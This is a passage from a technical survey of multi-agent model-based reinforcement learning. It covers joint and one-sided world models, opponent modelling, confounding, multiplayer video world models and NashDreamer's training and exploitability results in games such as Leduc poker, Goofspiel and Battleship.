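During training, the learner has both drivers' images and actions. It trains the model on the true embeddings and on mixtures in which a guess replaces one of them, so the guesses must be good enough to predict what the other driver sees. The transition network could also learn to treat "car 1" and "car 2" differently, although the cars are identical. To prevent this, the method runs the network twice, with the cars in opposite order, and averages the results.

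The policy then trains in imagined races of 15 steps that start from recorded situations. The same policy drives both cars, so the opponent improves along with it. The learner computes how a small change in steering would affect the predicted return and adjusts the policy accordingly. As in Dreamer, a critic estimates the reward beyond the 15 steps.

In a real race, a driver has only its own images. It estimates the other car's state, runs its own policy from that state to predict the other car's action, and updates both states with the joint transition network. DLC therefore assumes that the opponent follows the same policy as the driver, which is true when the driver races a copy of itself but may not be true against a different opponent.

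Schwarting and colleagues compared DLC with two variants. One also used the joint transition network but received the opponent's true latent state instead of a guess. The other predicted each car's future from that car's own state and action, so the cars in its imagined races could not affect each other. Each variant trained on 500 real races of 1,000 steps. They held tournaments with 100 races per pairing at several stages of training and repeated the experiment five times.

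The variant with separate predictions did best at first, because it had less to learn. After 200 races, both joint models had overtaken it, and after 500 they won 70–80% of their races against it. But when the cars drove alone, the separate model learned faster and the joint models were no better at the end, so the joint models' advantage came from dealing with the other car. DLC did about as well as the variant that received the opponent's true state, so its estimates of that state were good enough.

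This is good evidence for modelling both players in a game with physical contact, since the variants differed only in how they represented the opponent. It provides little evidence about how robust the policies are, because they raced only against one another and nobody trained a new driver to exploit them.

### Air hockey with the opponent as part of the table

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) uses a one-sided model for the Robot Air Hockey Challenge 2023, in which two robot arms play each other. The world model, DreamerV3, receives the agent's actions but not the opponent's. Its observations include the positions of the puck and the opponent's mallet, and it has to predict the opponent's movements in the same way as the puck's.

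The agent chooses a target position for its mallet 50 times a second and practises in imagined sequences of 50 steps, or one second. Longer imagined sequences made learning more stable and increased rewards. Training took 100 million simulated steps, about 23 days of play, on one workstation.

Self-play provided the opponents. At the start of each episode, the agent drew an opponent at random from a pool of frozen policies. A copy of the current agent joined the pool every 1,000 episodes, and once the pool held 25 policies, each new one replaced a random old one. To make the pool more varied, Orsula first trained three agents with different rewards:

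| Playing style | Scoring a goal | Conceding a goal | Causing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Aggressive | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |

A new balanced agent was then trained from scratch against a pool of the organisers' baseline player and eight saved versions of each of the three agents. The balanced reward penalises conceding more than it rewards scoring, because agents trained with equal weights kept their mallets too far forward and conceded goals to unfamiliar opponents. The training game is therefore not zero-sum, although the match is.

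To test whether self-play was necessary, Orsula also trained an agent only against the baseline player:

| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent against the baseline | 6.1–0.2 |
| Baseline-trained agent against the baseline | 14.5–0.1 |
| Baseline-trained agent against the self-play agent | 0.7–14.3 |

The baseline-trained agent did much better against the baseline but lost heavily to the opponent it had not trained against. Orsula had hoped that random variation in imagined play would prepare an agent for new opponents, but concluded that it does not. The model learned only from games against the baseline, so every imagined opponent was some version of it.

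A one-sided model can still be useful when the agent trains against a pool of opponents. As long as the pool doesn't change, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the opponent's identity is hidden. The solution is a best response to the average of the pool, which is what fictitious play requires. The model doesn't need to predict play against opponents outside the pool, because the next round of self-play supplies new data. But it has to be retrained as the pool changes, and it can't be reused against a new opponent without more play.

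The final entry normally used the balanced policy but switched to the aggressive one when behind and the defensive one when far ahead, so it adapted to the score and not to the opponent. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) describes self-play in this entry as a way to exploit and correct weaknesses in the agent's earlier behaviour. The match against the baseline-trained agent is only weak evidence that this worked, since that agent never trained to beat the self-play agent.

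### The rules of the game and the opponent's habits

Holeček and Lisý argue that a model without the opponent's actions can't learn the rules of a competitive game, however much data it has. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors and records only its own throws and the results. Paper wins 80% of the time, ties 10% and loses 10%. This would happen if the opponent threw rock 80% of the time under the normal rules. It would also happen in a different game in which chance alone decided the result of throwing paper.

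The two explanations fit the data equally well but lead to different advice. Under the normal rules, an agent that always throws paper will lose every round once the opponent switches to scissors, whereas in the game of chance the opponent can't counter that strategy. A model trained on these data describes how the game goes against this particular opponent, a problem Holeček and Lisý call "policy-physics entanglement". They add that a strong opponent can deliberately choose the actions for which the model is most wrong.

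A model that takes both players' throws as input doesn't have this problem. Rock-paper-scissors has nine joint actions, so a table can hold all the rules after one example of each. The data can come from players who behave quite differently from the policies that later train in the model.

Holeček and Lisý tested the argument on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 point, or 2 if either player throws paper. At equilibrium, each player throws rock 40% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 40%. The researchers trained two world models that differed only in their inputs. The joint model received both players' actions and observations, and the one-sided model received only one player's. They trained each for 1,000 steps with ten random seeds.

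Both models learned when the game ends, which moves are legal and what the players observe. The joint model also learned the payoffs exactly. The one-sided model's reward error grew during training until it exceeded its starting level and averaged about 1.0. Always predicting a reward of zero would give an average error of 0.96 when both players use the equilibrium. The reward for a given throw depended on what the opponent did, and the opponent's policy kept changing.

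This test is close to the worst case for a one-sided model, because the hidden throw immediately decides the reward. In air hockey, the agent sees the opponent's mallet at every step, so the model can learn how a puck bounces off a mallet without knowing the opponent's actions. But its predictions of where the mallet will go next still depend on the opponent's habits.

Hidden information makes the problem worse, as Holeček and Lisý illustrate with Battleship. A one-sided model trained on past opponents might learn that their fleets tended to be in certain places when the agent's own fleet had a certain layout. Against a new opponent, hits and misses would contradict these predictions, leaving the model in an unreliable state that would be useless for planning.

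Holeček and Lisý conclude that training a joint model centrally is a "mathematical necessity", and their system, NashDreamer, does so. Their argument supports this for learning the rules, but it doesn't show that a one-sided model can't produce strong policies. Orsula's agent learned a strong policy with a one-sided model, in a game where the opponent is visible and varied.

A compromise is to tell the model which opponent it is facing. Holeček and Lisý describe an air-combat system by Lu and Chen (2025) whose world model receives two learned vectors, or embeddings, one for the agent and one for the opponent. For a new opponent, the system starts from a random embedding, so it depends on the model generalising to opponents it has never seen. Holeček and Lisý object that such a system has no fixed joint policy, which would make NashConv undefined. That seems too strong, because if the system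 draws its random embedding from a fixed distribution, it follows a randomised policy that researchers could train an opponent to exploit. The harder problem is that a single embedding must represent both the opponent's identity and how it will react to the agent's next change of policy.

### A separate model of the opponent

If the agent can see the opponent's actions, it can learn a joint-action model of the game's rules and a second model that predicts those actions. When the opponent changes its habits, only the second model goes out of date.

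*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu et al., 2022) takes this approach for opponents that may be fixed, learning, or reasoning about the agent. An opponent model fitted to past behaviour always lags behind opponents that learn or reason. The method therefore uses the environment model to simulate how the opponent might improve, then how it might respond to the agent's reply, and so on. Each round of this recursive imagination produces another candidate model of the opponent.

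In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent has thrown rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. The starting model, level 0, predicts the same frequencies. The agent's best reply is paper, so a level-1 opponent who expects this will throw scissors. The agent's best reply to that is rock, so a level-2 opponent will throw paper.

The agent doesn't know which level it faces, so it weights the candidate models by how well each matches the opponent's actions. Under Bayes' rule, these weights can shift quickly. Suppose the level-1 and level-2 models give their preferred throw a probability of 80% and the others 10% each, and the agent starts with equal weights. The three models give two scissors in a row probabilities of 0.04, 0.64 and 0.01. If the opponent then throws scissors twice, the weights become 6%, 93% and 1%, and the agent starts throwing rock.

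Yu and colleagues reported that their method adapted better than earlier methods to opponents that had fixed policies, learned, or reasoned about the agent. Its predictions depend on the environment model being right about replies the opponent hasn't yet made, a weakness it shares with the model in the risky-move game. The method also requires observing the opponent's actions, which is often impossible in games with hidden information.

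### Adapting to an opponent or being safe against all of them

Opponent modelling aims to earn as much as possible against the current opponent. NashDreamer and most theory on two-player zero-sum games instead seek an equilibrium, where the opponent can't reduce a player's payoff by changing strategy. These goals conflict even when the rules are known exactly.

Against an opponent who throws rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, always throwing paper earns 0.4 per round, while the equilibrium earns 0. But paper loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to scissors. A player can compromise, for example by throwing paper with probability 0.25 and following the equilibrium otherwise. This earns 0.1 per round against this opponent and loses at most 0.25 per round against anyone. An opponent who knows that the agent adapts could also throw rock for a while to induce it to throw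 paper, then switch to scissors.

In Orsula's results, the baseline-trained agent beat the baseline by 14.4 goals and lost to the self-play agent by 13.6. The self-play agent beat the baseline by 5.9 and would on average draw with a copy of itself. If the next opponent will be either the baseline or the self-play agent, and the aim is the largest average goal difference, the baseline-trained agent is the better choice only if the chance of meeting the baseline is above about 62%. If only winning matters, there is little reason to choose it, since both agents beat the baseline easily.

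The choice of measure can determine which side appears to be right. In a 13-card bidding game, Holeček and Lisý trained opponents to exploit NashDreamer and a version of its learning method without a world model. The opponents gained less than half as much against NashDreamer as against the other version, yet the two agents' win rates in direct matches were about the same. Direct matches can't reveal weaknesses that the opponent doesn't know how to exploit. But those weaknesses may not matter to a player who will only meet ordinary opponents.

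The case for playing an equilibrium is much weaker outside two-player zero-sum games. At the one-lane bridge, drivers who follow different equilibria can crash, so the safe policy is to find out what the other driver does. In mixed-motive games, modelling the other player may be necessary for coordination as well as useful for exploitation.

### When the players know something that the model does not

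Even a model that receives both players' actions can misestimate their effects if a hidden factor influences both the players' choices and their rewards, a problem statisticians call confounding. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) adds confounding to Markov games and illustrates it with a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In the example, two friends decide in each round whether to stay silent or betray each other. Each friend's circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence or the mood of the judge, are hidden but affect the payoff. Each friend also has an instinct about what to do, which depends on those circumstances. The instinct is always right about the circumstances in one world and always wrong in the other.

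If the friends ignore their instincts, the two worlds are indistinguishable. Always betraying is an equilibrium in both and gives each friend −1.9 per round. If both follow their instincts, each gets 0 in the first world and −2.4 in the second, where they could get 0 by always doing the opposite. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that such a pair of worlds exists for every Markov game in which at least one player has two or more actions, and that the differences in payoff can be arbitrarily large.

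This matters when a world model learns from recordings of people. A model trained on friends who follow their instincts in the first world will predict an average payoff of 0, because the friends tended to choose each action when it suited the circumstances. If a planner then picks actions without knowing the instincts, its actions no longer tend to suit the circumstances, and the friends face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. This error can occur even when the data contain many examples of every joint action, so it differs from a gap in coverage. Choosing actions at random while collecting data avoids the error, because random actions can't depend on anything hidden.

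Maiti and Bareinboim give two learning algorithms. The first is a version of Nash-VI's optimistic value iteration that treats each player's instinct as private information and adds all the instincts to the model's state. Each player still acts only on its own instinct, but the learner must see everyone's after each step. The bound on the number of episodes is larger than in an ordinary Markov game by a factor of the number of joint actions squared, which is 10,000 for two players with ten actions each.

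The second algorithm works when a player never sees the opponent's instinct. Both players first choose actions at random, and the learner then separates the recorded rewards and transitions by instinct. This requires different instincts to produce different patterns in the data, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. In the prisoner's dilemma, the algorithm learned from 100,000 random samples and then played 10,000 rounds against each of two standard strategies. Its total payoff stayed near zero, while tit-for-tat ended at about −35,000 and always betraying at about −23,000.

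A second test used small simulated worlds in which gusts of wind moved the targets, blocked the agents' sensors and pushed the agents. Agents that could use the push as a signal earned more than those that couldn't, as expected given their extra input. Their advantage grew with the number of gusts. In the game with an adversary, it rose from 3.09 without wind to 29.39 with three or more gusts. The result supports recording what players were inclined to do, where that is possible. Once this inclination is part of a player's private observations, the usual methods for games with hidden information apply.

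### Video models with several players

In 2026, several groups trained models that generate video for more than one player. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (Hu, Volhejn et al., 2026) presents MIRA, a 5-billion-parameter model of Rocket League, a game in which two teams of cars try to hit a ball into each other's goal. MIRA generates the views of all four players at 20 frames per second on one Nvidia B200 GPU, and people can play in it with a keyboard. An earlier two-player racing model, *Multiverse*, learned from just over four hours of one-on-one footage from Gran Turismo 4, at 48×64 pixels per player.

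A multiplayer model has to learn which player's key presses move which car. MIRA stacks the four players' views in a fixed order and combines their action streams in the same order. Every part of every view receives all four players' actions, and the model learns from the data which ones matter for that part. A player's action can therefore affect any view that shows that player's car, as in a collision, but nothing forces the model to assign the action to the right car.

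Fixed positions limit the model to four players, and the model may learn different behaviour for player 1 and player 3 although they drive identical cars. *Gamma-World* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one action encoder for every player and adds the result only to that player's part of the video. It represents the players' identities as points equally far from one another, like the corners of a triangle or a tetrahedron, and gives each player a random point during training. The model then treats all identities alike, and a model trained with two players can generate games with four without more training. DLC averaged over the two orders of the cars for the same purpose, to treat the players alike.

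Hu and colleagues measured how accurately their model responds to key presses by training a separate network to recognise the presses from video. They compared this network's precision on generated video with its precision on real video that had passed through the same compression. A smaller single-player model scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect, and rare key presses scored lower than common ones. They didn't report this measure for the four-player model. In about 40 minutes of human play, they counted around 80 boosts and 30 jumps that no player had commanded, or nearly three a minute.

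Some of these errors show that a joint-action model can still absorb the players' habits. Hu and colleagues collected all 10,000 hours of their data from matches between copies of one strong bot, Nexto. The bots start almost every match by boosting towards the ball, so the data contain few examples of a car that waits at kickoff. MIRA sometimes makes the player's car boost at kickoff even if the player does nothing. The model received the actions, but they hardly varied at kickoff, so it couldn't learn what difference they made. This is the missing-deviations problem from the section on fixed data, and MIRA is large enough to make the wrong outcome look convincing on video.

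Nexto also receives the game's complete internal state, while MIRA receives only the four players' screens. Nexto's actions may therefore depend on information that MIRA lacks, which is the kind of confounding that Maiti and Bareinboim describe. The effect is probably small because the four screens together show most of what matters.

During training, Hu and colleagues sometimes hid a player's actions, so MIRA learned to predict what that player's car would do. It can therefore control the cars of absent players, and a person can play against them. A policy trained only against these cars would learn to exploit Nexto's habits, much as Orsula's agent learned to beat the baseline.

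Hu and colleagues hope that models like MIRA will become accurate enough to train and evaluate interacting agents, but they report no policy trained inside MIRA. Gamma-World's tests covered video quality, how well the model follows actions, and whether the players' views agree. DLC is much smaller, but its researchers trained competing policies inside the model and then raced them in the real game.

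A similar experiment in MIRA would face several obstacles. The model generates video but no rewards, so a learner would have to recognise goals on the screen, where the score is sometimes wrong after a goal. It bases each prediction on the last two seconds of play, and it generates a match at only about 1.4 times real speed per processor, far slower than Dreamer's latent imagination. Its mistakes could also reward bad play. When nobody touches the ball for a while, the ball tends to speed up and roll towards a goal, because a still ball is rare in the data. A policy trained in MIRA might learn to wait for goals that would not happen in the real game. Matches against Nexto in the real game would quickly reveal this flaw in the policy.

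## Card and board games with hidden information: training inside a learned model

Holeček and Lisý built NashDreamer for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, such as poker and Battleship. Unlike MIRA's developers, they trained policies inside the system's world model and then measured how much an opponent could gain against those policies in the real game.

Holeček and Lisý are motivated by automated cyber defence, where researchers often speed up their emulators by simplifying the attacker, the defender or the network. A model learned from a small number of runs on the full system could generate practice games instead. NashDreamer adds games generated by its learned model to the training of an existing algorithm, so the fair test is to compare that algorithm with and without the model after the same amount of real play.

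### Why two learners can circle an equilibrium

A policy-gradient method adjusts a policy directly, making actions that have led to high rewards more likely. When two such learners play matching pennies, they can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Suppose player 1, who wins if the coins match, shows heads 80% of the time, and player 2 shows heads half the time. Player 2 gains by showing tails more often. Once player 2 mostly shows tails, player 1 does better with tails too. Player 2 then goes back to heads, player 1 follows, and the cycle repeats.

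If the learning steps are infinitely small, the product of the four probabilities (heads and tails for each player) stays constant. Here it starts at 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04. At the equilibrium it would be 0.0625, so the players never reach it.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved this for a large family of learners. Each player adds up each action's past payoffs and favours the actions with the highest totals, while a penalty keeps the policy partly random. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, then from almost any starting point the policies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began. The proof finds a quantity that stays constant, like the product above. It also shows that a set of starting points keeps its volume during learning, so the set can't shrink onto the equilibrium.

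The players' policies, averaged over time, converge to the equilibrium, and their regret is low. But a neural network's policies are hard to average, so researchers want the current policy itself to converge. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extended the cycling proof to games with many steps and hidden information.

With ordinary step sizes, the policies can even move away from the equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý ran REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method in DreamerV3, on rock-paper-scissors, starting at the equilibrium, and the policy drifted away. A much larger bonus for randomising only slowed this drift.

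### Two ways to stop the circling

Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD) changes the rewards. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train DeepNash, which won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert human players. RNaD repeats three steps:

1. Take a reference policy for each player and change player i's reward to

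   rᵢ − η · log( πᵢ(aᵢ) / refᵢ(aᵢ) ) + η · log( π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) / ref₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) )

   where ref is the reference policy and η sets the strength of the change.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their policies settle.
3. Make those policies the new reference, and start again.

Suppose the reference policy shows heads half the time, η is 0.2, and a player shows heads 80% of the time. The player loses 0.094 in reward whenever it shows heads and gains 0.183 whenever it shows tails. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game stays zero-sum. The more often a player chooses an action, the less attractive that action becomes, which damps the circling. Perolat and colleagues proved in 2020 that this kind of change makes the policies converge exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the changed game.

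That equilibrium isn't the one the players want, because the reference pulls it to one side. Resetting the reference removes the pull. The DeepNash paper works through the first round for matching pennies with η = 0.2 and a poor starting reference, and the same calculation gives the later rounds:

| Round | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
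| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which CCE-MASAC used in the search for traffic equilibria, leaves the rewards alone and restricts the policy update instead. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, have each player choose the new policy that maximises

expected action value − α · KL(new policy, magnet) − (1/η) · KL(new policy, current policy)

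The magnet is a fixed policy, usually one that plays every action equally often. The last term keeps each step small.

With a uniform magnet, both players converge exponentially fast to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to the other when payoffs include a bonus for randomising. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and α is 0.2, the player chooses the worse one 0.7% of the time. An opponent can exploit such mistakes, so MMD with a fixed magnet does not reach a Nash equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues also tried lowering α over time and letting the magnet follow the policy. In small games, both versions did about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker games. They did not prove that either version reaches a Nash equilibrium.

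MMD closely resembles ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which also limit the size of each update and reward randomness. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore suspected that earlier researchers had tuned the ordinary methods badly, with too small a bonus for randomising. In more than 7,000 training runs on five games, methods built on game theory, including PSRO and RNaD, did not outperform tuned MMD, PPO and a variant of PPO. So a policy-gradient method can avoid circling if it has enough randomness and small enough steps.

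Holeček and Lisý use RNaD as the main learner in NashDreamer because of its convergence guarantee, and also test MMD.

### One model of the game, two private memories

NashDreamer's world model is a joint-action model, which lets it learn the rules separately from the opponent's habits. Like Dreamer's, its latent state has a memory part and a random part. An encoder infers the random part from the observations during training, and a second network predicts it without them. NashDreamer's memory part depends on both players' actions, and its encoder takes both players' observations as input. From this central state, the model predicts the reward, whether the game has ended, and each player's legal moves and observation.

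The central state contains both players' private information, so neither player may act on it. Each player therefore has its own recurrent network, which builds a private memory from only that player's actions and observations and uses it in place of the information set.

Two training losses link these memories to the central state:

- The joint loss requires the two private memories together to reconstruct the central state.
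- The individual loss requires each private memory to reconstruct its own player's latest observation and previous action.

The joint loss assumes that the two players' records together determine the full history. In poker, for example, the two hands and the public cards include everything that has mattered so far. A card still in the deck can be treated as undrawn until a player sees it.

Without the individual loss, the joint loss could leave one player with a useless memory. If player 1 sees everything and player 2 sees very little, player 1's memory alone would be enough to reconstruct the central state, so the joint loss would not force player 2's memory to record what player 2 knows.

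In NashDreamer, each player's actor network takes only that player's private memory as input. The critic uses both players' memories, but only during training. After training, a player needs only its own memory and actor, and unlike the drivers in Deep Latent Competition, it doesn't have to guess the opponent's state. NashDreamer also does no planning during play, whereas *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) uses a learned model to search at decision time.

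### Imagined games start at the first move

An imagined game proceeds as follows:

1. The model predicts each player's legal moves from the central state.
2. Each actor picks a move using its own private memory.
3. The model advances the central state with the joint action and draws the next random part from the second network.
4. The model decodes what each player would now observe.
5. Each private memory takes in its own player's imagined observation.

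Dreamer skips step 4 in imagination, since its actor works directly on the latent state. NashDreamer needs the observations because they determine what each player knows. Decoding takes little compute for the short lists of numbers in these tests. For images it would be slow, and errors would build up, so Holeček and Lisý suggest predicting a compact summary of each observation instead.

Dreamer starts its imagined sequences from any recorded situation, while NashDreamer always starts from the beginning of the game. One reason is that a private memory that starts mid-game lacks the earlier clues about what the opponent holds.

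The other reason to start imagined games from the deal is that recorded positions reflect old policies. Suppose player 2 used to bet with both jacks and kings, and now bets only with kings. In many of the recorded positions where player 2 has bet, it holds a jack. If player 1 practised from those positions, it would learn to call too often. When both players start from the deal and use their current policies, player 2 holds a king whenever it bets. The drawback is that long games need long imagined sequences.

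At every training step, the learner collects 64 new real games and updates the model on them. It then freezes the model and generates one imagined game for every decision point in the real ones, or 5 per real game in five-card Goofspiel and 28 in Battleship. It updates the policies on the real and imagined games together. During the first 1,000 steps (2,000 in larger games), the policies learn from real games only, so they don't practise in an untrained model.

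### The convergence result

Holeček and Lisý first describe a model that matches the game exactly. It has one latent state for every history, and it gives a player the same private memory for two histories only when the player can't tell them apart. They prove that this model has a lower training loss than models that give a single history several latent states, and than models that get the players' information wrong, for example by giving a player the same memory in two situations the player can distinguish.

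If the world model matches the game and stays fixed, and RNaD runs exactly, the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium of the real game.

Holeček and Lisý say that none of these conditions holds in practice. The model keeps changing while the policies learn, and neural networks trained on sampled games only approximate RNaD. The result also doesn't cover approximately correct models. The robustness theorem of Subramanian and colleagues does, but only for games in which the players see the full state.

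RNaD's guarantee is also limited. The 2020 proof by Perolat and colleagues covers only games in which every equilibrium gives every action some probability, though they conjectured that the result holds more widely. Poker falls outside the proof, because giving every action some probability would mean sometimes folding an unbeatable hand to a bet, which loses money. This may not matter much in practice. Three-card Goofspiel is also outside the proof because it has an equilibrium without any randomness, yet NashDreamer with RNaD reached that equilibrium.

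### When ignoring the cards lowers the loss

The exact model has a lower loss than those two kinds of flawed model, but a third kind can beat it. In posterior collapse, the encoder stops recording what chance has done. This can happen for the following reason:

1. After a chance event, such as a deal, the encoder sees the outcome and stores it in the random part of the state.
2. The second network has to predict the random part without seeing the outcome. If there are K equally likely outcomes, the best it can do is to give each a probability of 1/K. The KL divergence between the two networks is then log K, using natural logarithms.
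3. The training loss counts this gap twice, with a weight of 1 to train the second network and a weight of 0.1 to keep the encoder predictable. Even a perfect model therefore pays 1.1 × log K for every such event.
4. An encoder that ignores the event pays nothing for the gap. The model then predicts some observations and rewards wrongly, but the loss for those errors may be smaller.

Holeček and Lisý construct a game that begins with a random event with 101 equally likely outcomes. The outcome shifts one observed number and the final reward, each by at most 1 on the model's scale. The exact model has a loss of 1.1 × log 101, or about 5.08, while a model that ignores the outcome and predicts averages has a loss of at most 0.94. Longer training wouldn't help, because the wrong model has the lower loss. The same argument applies to single-agent DreamerV3.

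Yet Dreamer works well on Atari and Minecraft. The randomness in Atari benchmarks often has few outcomes, such as whether the game repeats the last action, so recording it takes few bits. Minecraft's worlds are random, but most of each new frame is predictable from earlier ones, and a few wrong pixels rarely change what the player should do.

Leduc poker uses six cards, a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player gets one private card, a public card follows, and there are two rounds of betting. The private deal has 30 possible outcomes, so recording it adds 1.1 × log 30, or about 3.74, to the model's loss. Confusing a jack with a king changes only a few of the numbers that the model has to predict, but the difference between the two cards can decide who wins. With the default weights, the model was often unsure which card a player held and gave several cards a score of 0.3 or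 more. A player practising in that model has little chance to learn when to bet.

An obvious remedy, removing the 0.1 term that pulls the encoder towards the second network, lets the encoder keep changing which code stands for which card, and the second network can't keep up. Holeček and Lisý compared three settings in Leduc. In the table, the gap is the KL divergence from step 2, and the last column gives the share of predicted chance outcomes that match no possible outcome in the game.

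| Weights (encoder, second network) | Gap at the private deal (ideal 3.40) | Gap at the public card (ideal 1.39) | Impossible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.45 | 43% |
| Tuned (0.01, 0.1) | 2.9 | 1.45 | 7% |
| No pull on the encoder (0, 0.1) | 3.45 | 2.4 | 63% |

With the default weights, the gap at the deal is less than half of what it should be, which is a sign of collapse. Without the pull, the model records every deal, but the second network spreads its predictions over codes that don't represent anything. This setting produced the worst policies, although in theory it avoids collapse.

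The tuned model still sometimes deals the same card to both players, because it represents the deal with two six-valued variables that the loss treats as independent. Holeček and Lisý also tried a single variable with 34 values, enough for all 30 deals. That model learned to reveal player 1's card on the first turn and player 2's on the second. The timing is wrong, but it did little harm because each player still saw its card before having to use it.

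No fixed weights are safe in general, because the penalty for recording chance events depends on how often the players reach them, and that changes as the policies improve. A large number of outcomes doesn't always cause trouble, though. NashDreamer did well with the default weights in 13-card Goofspiel, where the point cards come up in random order.

### Exact and approximate NashConv

In small games, Holeček and Lisý calculate NashConv exactly, using the real game rather than the learned model. They tabulate the trained actor's action probabilities at every information set. They then fix one player's table and work backwards from the end of the game to find the other player's best response. Since the best response must choose one action for a whole information set, they average over the possible histories, weighted by how likely chance and the fixed player are to produce them. In a zero-sum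 game the policies' own payoffs cancel, so NashConv is the sum of the two best-response payoffs.

This used to be practical only in small games such as Leduc, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do it in less than two minutes on ordinary hardware for five games with millions of information sets, including Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

For 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship, Holeček and Lisý instead froze a policy and trained ten PPO attackers against it from each seat, for 3,000 steps each. Every attacker then played 100,000 games. They took the most successful attacker for each seat and added the two payoffs.

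As with any trained opponent, this gives only a lower bound, so a low figure can mean that the policy is robust or that the attackers were weak. Holeček and Lisý argue that 3,000 steps are enough because beating a fixed opponent is a single-agent problem. They also check that the best attacker earns at least as much as the frozen policy would in the same seat. All their main results pass this check, but that doesn't show that the attackers came close to a best response.

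Stronger attackers may find more weaknesses. *Approximate exploitability* describes attackers that combine reinforcement learning with search. They came close to the exact exploitability in small games, and in a large game they learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent. Exploitability estimates for different methods are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same budget, and even then one method's weaknesses may be harder to find than another's.

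### Results over ten runs

Holeček and Lisý trained each method with ten random seeds. Each run lasted 30,000 steps, or about 1.9 million real games. They also tested RNaD with a replay buffer, which stores old games so that RNaD can train on them again. This is the simplest way to learn more from the same real games.

**Five-card Goofspiel.** In Goofspiel, players bid cards for a revealed point card, and the higher bid wins it. In this version, each player learns only who won the round, not what the other bid. NashDreamer ended about as close to equilibrium as RNaD alone and needed far less real play to get there, but replay brought a similar benefit. This version has no chance events, and the model learned the rules almost exactly. Within 1,000 steps, it could predict the legal moves and when the game ends. The reward took longest to learn, probably because it comes only at the end of the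 game.

In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, neither player sees the other's marks, and a player who tries an occupied square is told so and moves again. NashDreamer with RNaD matched RNaD's final result with about a quarter of the real play, then kept improving. Throughout training, it also performed better than RNaD with replay. Adding the learned model to MMD sped up learning, but MMD alone eventually caught up.

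In Leduc poker, NashDreamer with the default weights did worse than RNaD without a model. With the tuned weights, it came close to RNaD with replay. The weights were tuned specifically for this game, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a new card game without similar tuning.

For the two larger games, the table gives approximate NashConv at the end of training, where lower is better. The ranges are two standard deviations across the ten runs.

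| Method | 13-card Goofspiel | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| RNaD | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 1.155 ± 0.183 |
| RNaD with replay | 0.499 ± 0.074 | 1.223 ± 0.120 |
| NashDreamer with RNaD | 0.168 ± 0.139 | 1.169 ± 0.256 |
| MMD | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 1.022 ± 0.150 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.763 ± 0.075 | 0.817 ± 0.161 |

The ranges are wide and overlap, but they describe individual runs. The uncertainty in the average of ten runs is about a third as large, so the model's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance in either Goofspiel with RNaD (0.168 against 0.356) or Battleship with MMD (0.817 against 1.022).

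In the other two comparisons, the final figures with and without the model are about the same. In Battleship, the model helped RNaD early on (1.199 with the model and 1.416 without it after a third of the training), but RNaD alone then caught up. So the model helped whichever learner was better suited to the game, and the choice of learner mattered at least as much as the model. In Goofspiel, for example, RNaD without a model was far ahead of MMD with one.

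The agents rank differently when they play each other. In Battleship, NashDreamer with RNaD beat every other method, winning 61.5% of its games against NashDreamer with MMD, yet the attackers gained much more against it (1.169 versus 0.817). MMD alone lost to every other method but was harder to exploit than NashDreamer with RNaD. Rudolph and colleagues explain that this can happen because strategies in games with hidden information can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

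The experiments made learning easier in two ways. The inputs were complete summaries of what each player knew, while a real application might provide only the latest observation. In five-card Goofspiel, NashDreamer did almost as well with single observations, which suggests that the private memories work. Holeček and Lisý also used their knowledge of each game to choose the size of the random part, such as 13 values for 13 point cards. They say that a larger, generic size is possible, and a designer who didn't know the possible chance outcomes would have to use one.

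NashDreamer reduces only the amount of real play. To reach a NashConv similar to that of RNaD alone, it trained on roughly ten times as many steps, counting real and imagined ones together. The extra training is worthwhile if each real step requires running a full computer network. The five test games are fast simulators, so the results show how much the model reduces real play but not whether it can learn a system as complicated as a computer network under attack.

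## Hidden information: searching ahead in a learned model

NashDreamer's model generates practice games, and once training ends, each player acts from a fixed policy. A player could also keep the model and use it to search ahead before every move. DeepMind's MuZero does this in games where both players see everything. With hidden cards, the same kind of search can lead to bad moves even if the model is perfect, so Kubíček and Lisý had to change both the model and the search.

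### MuZero

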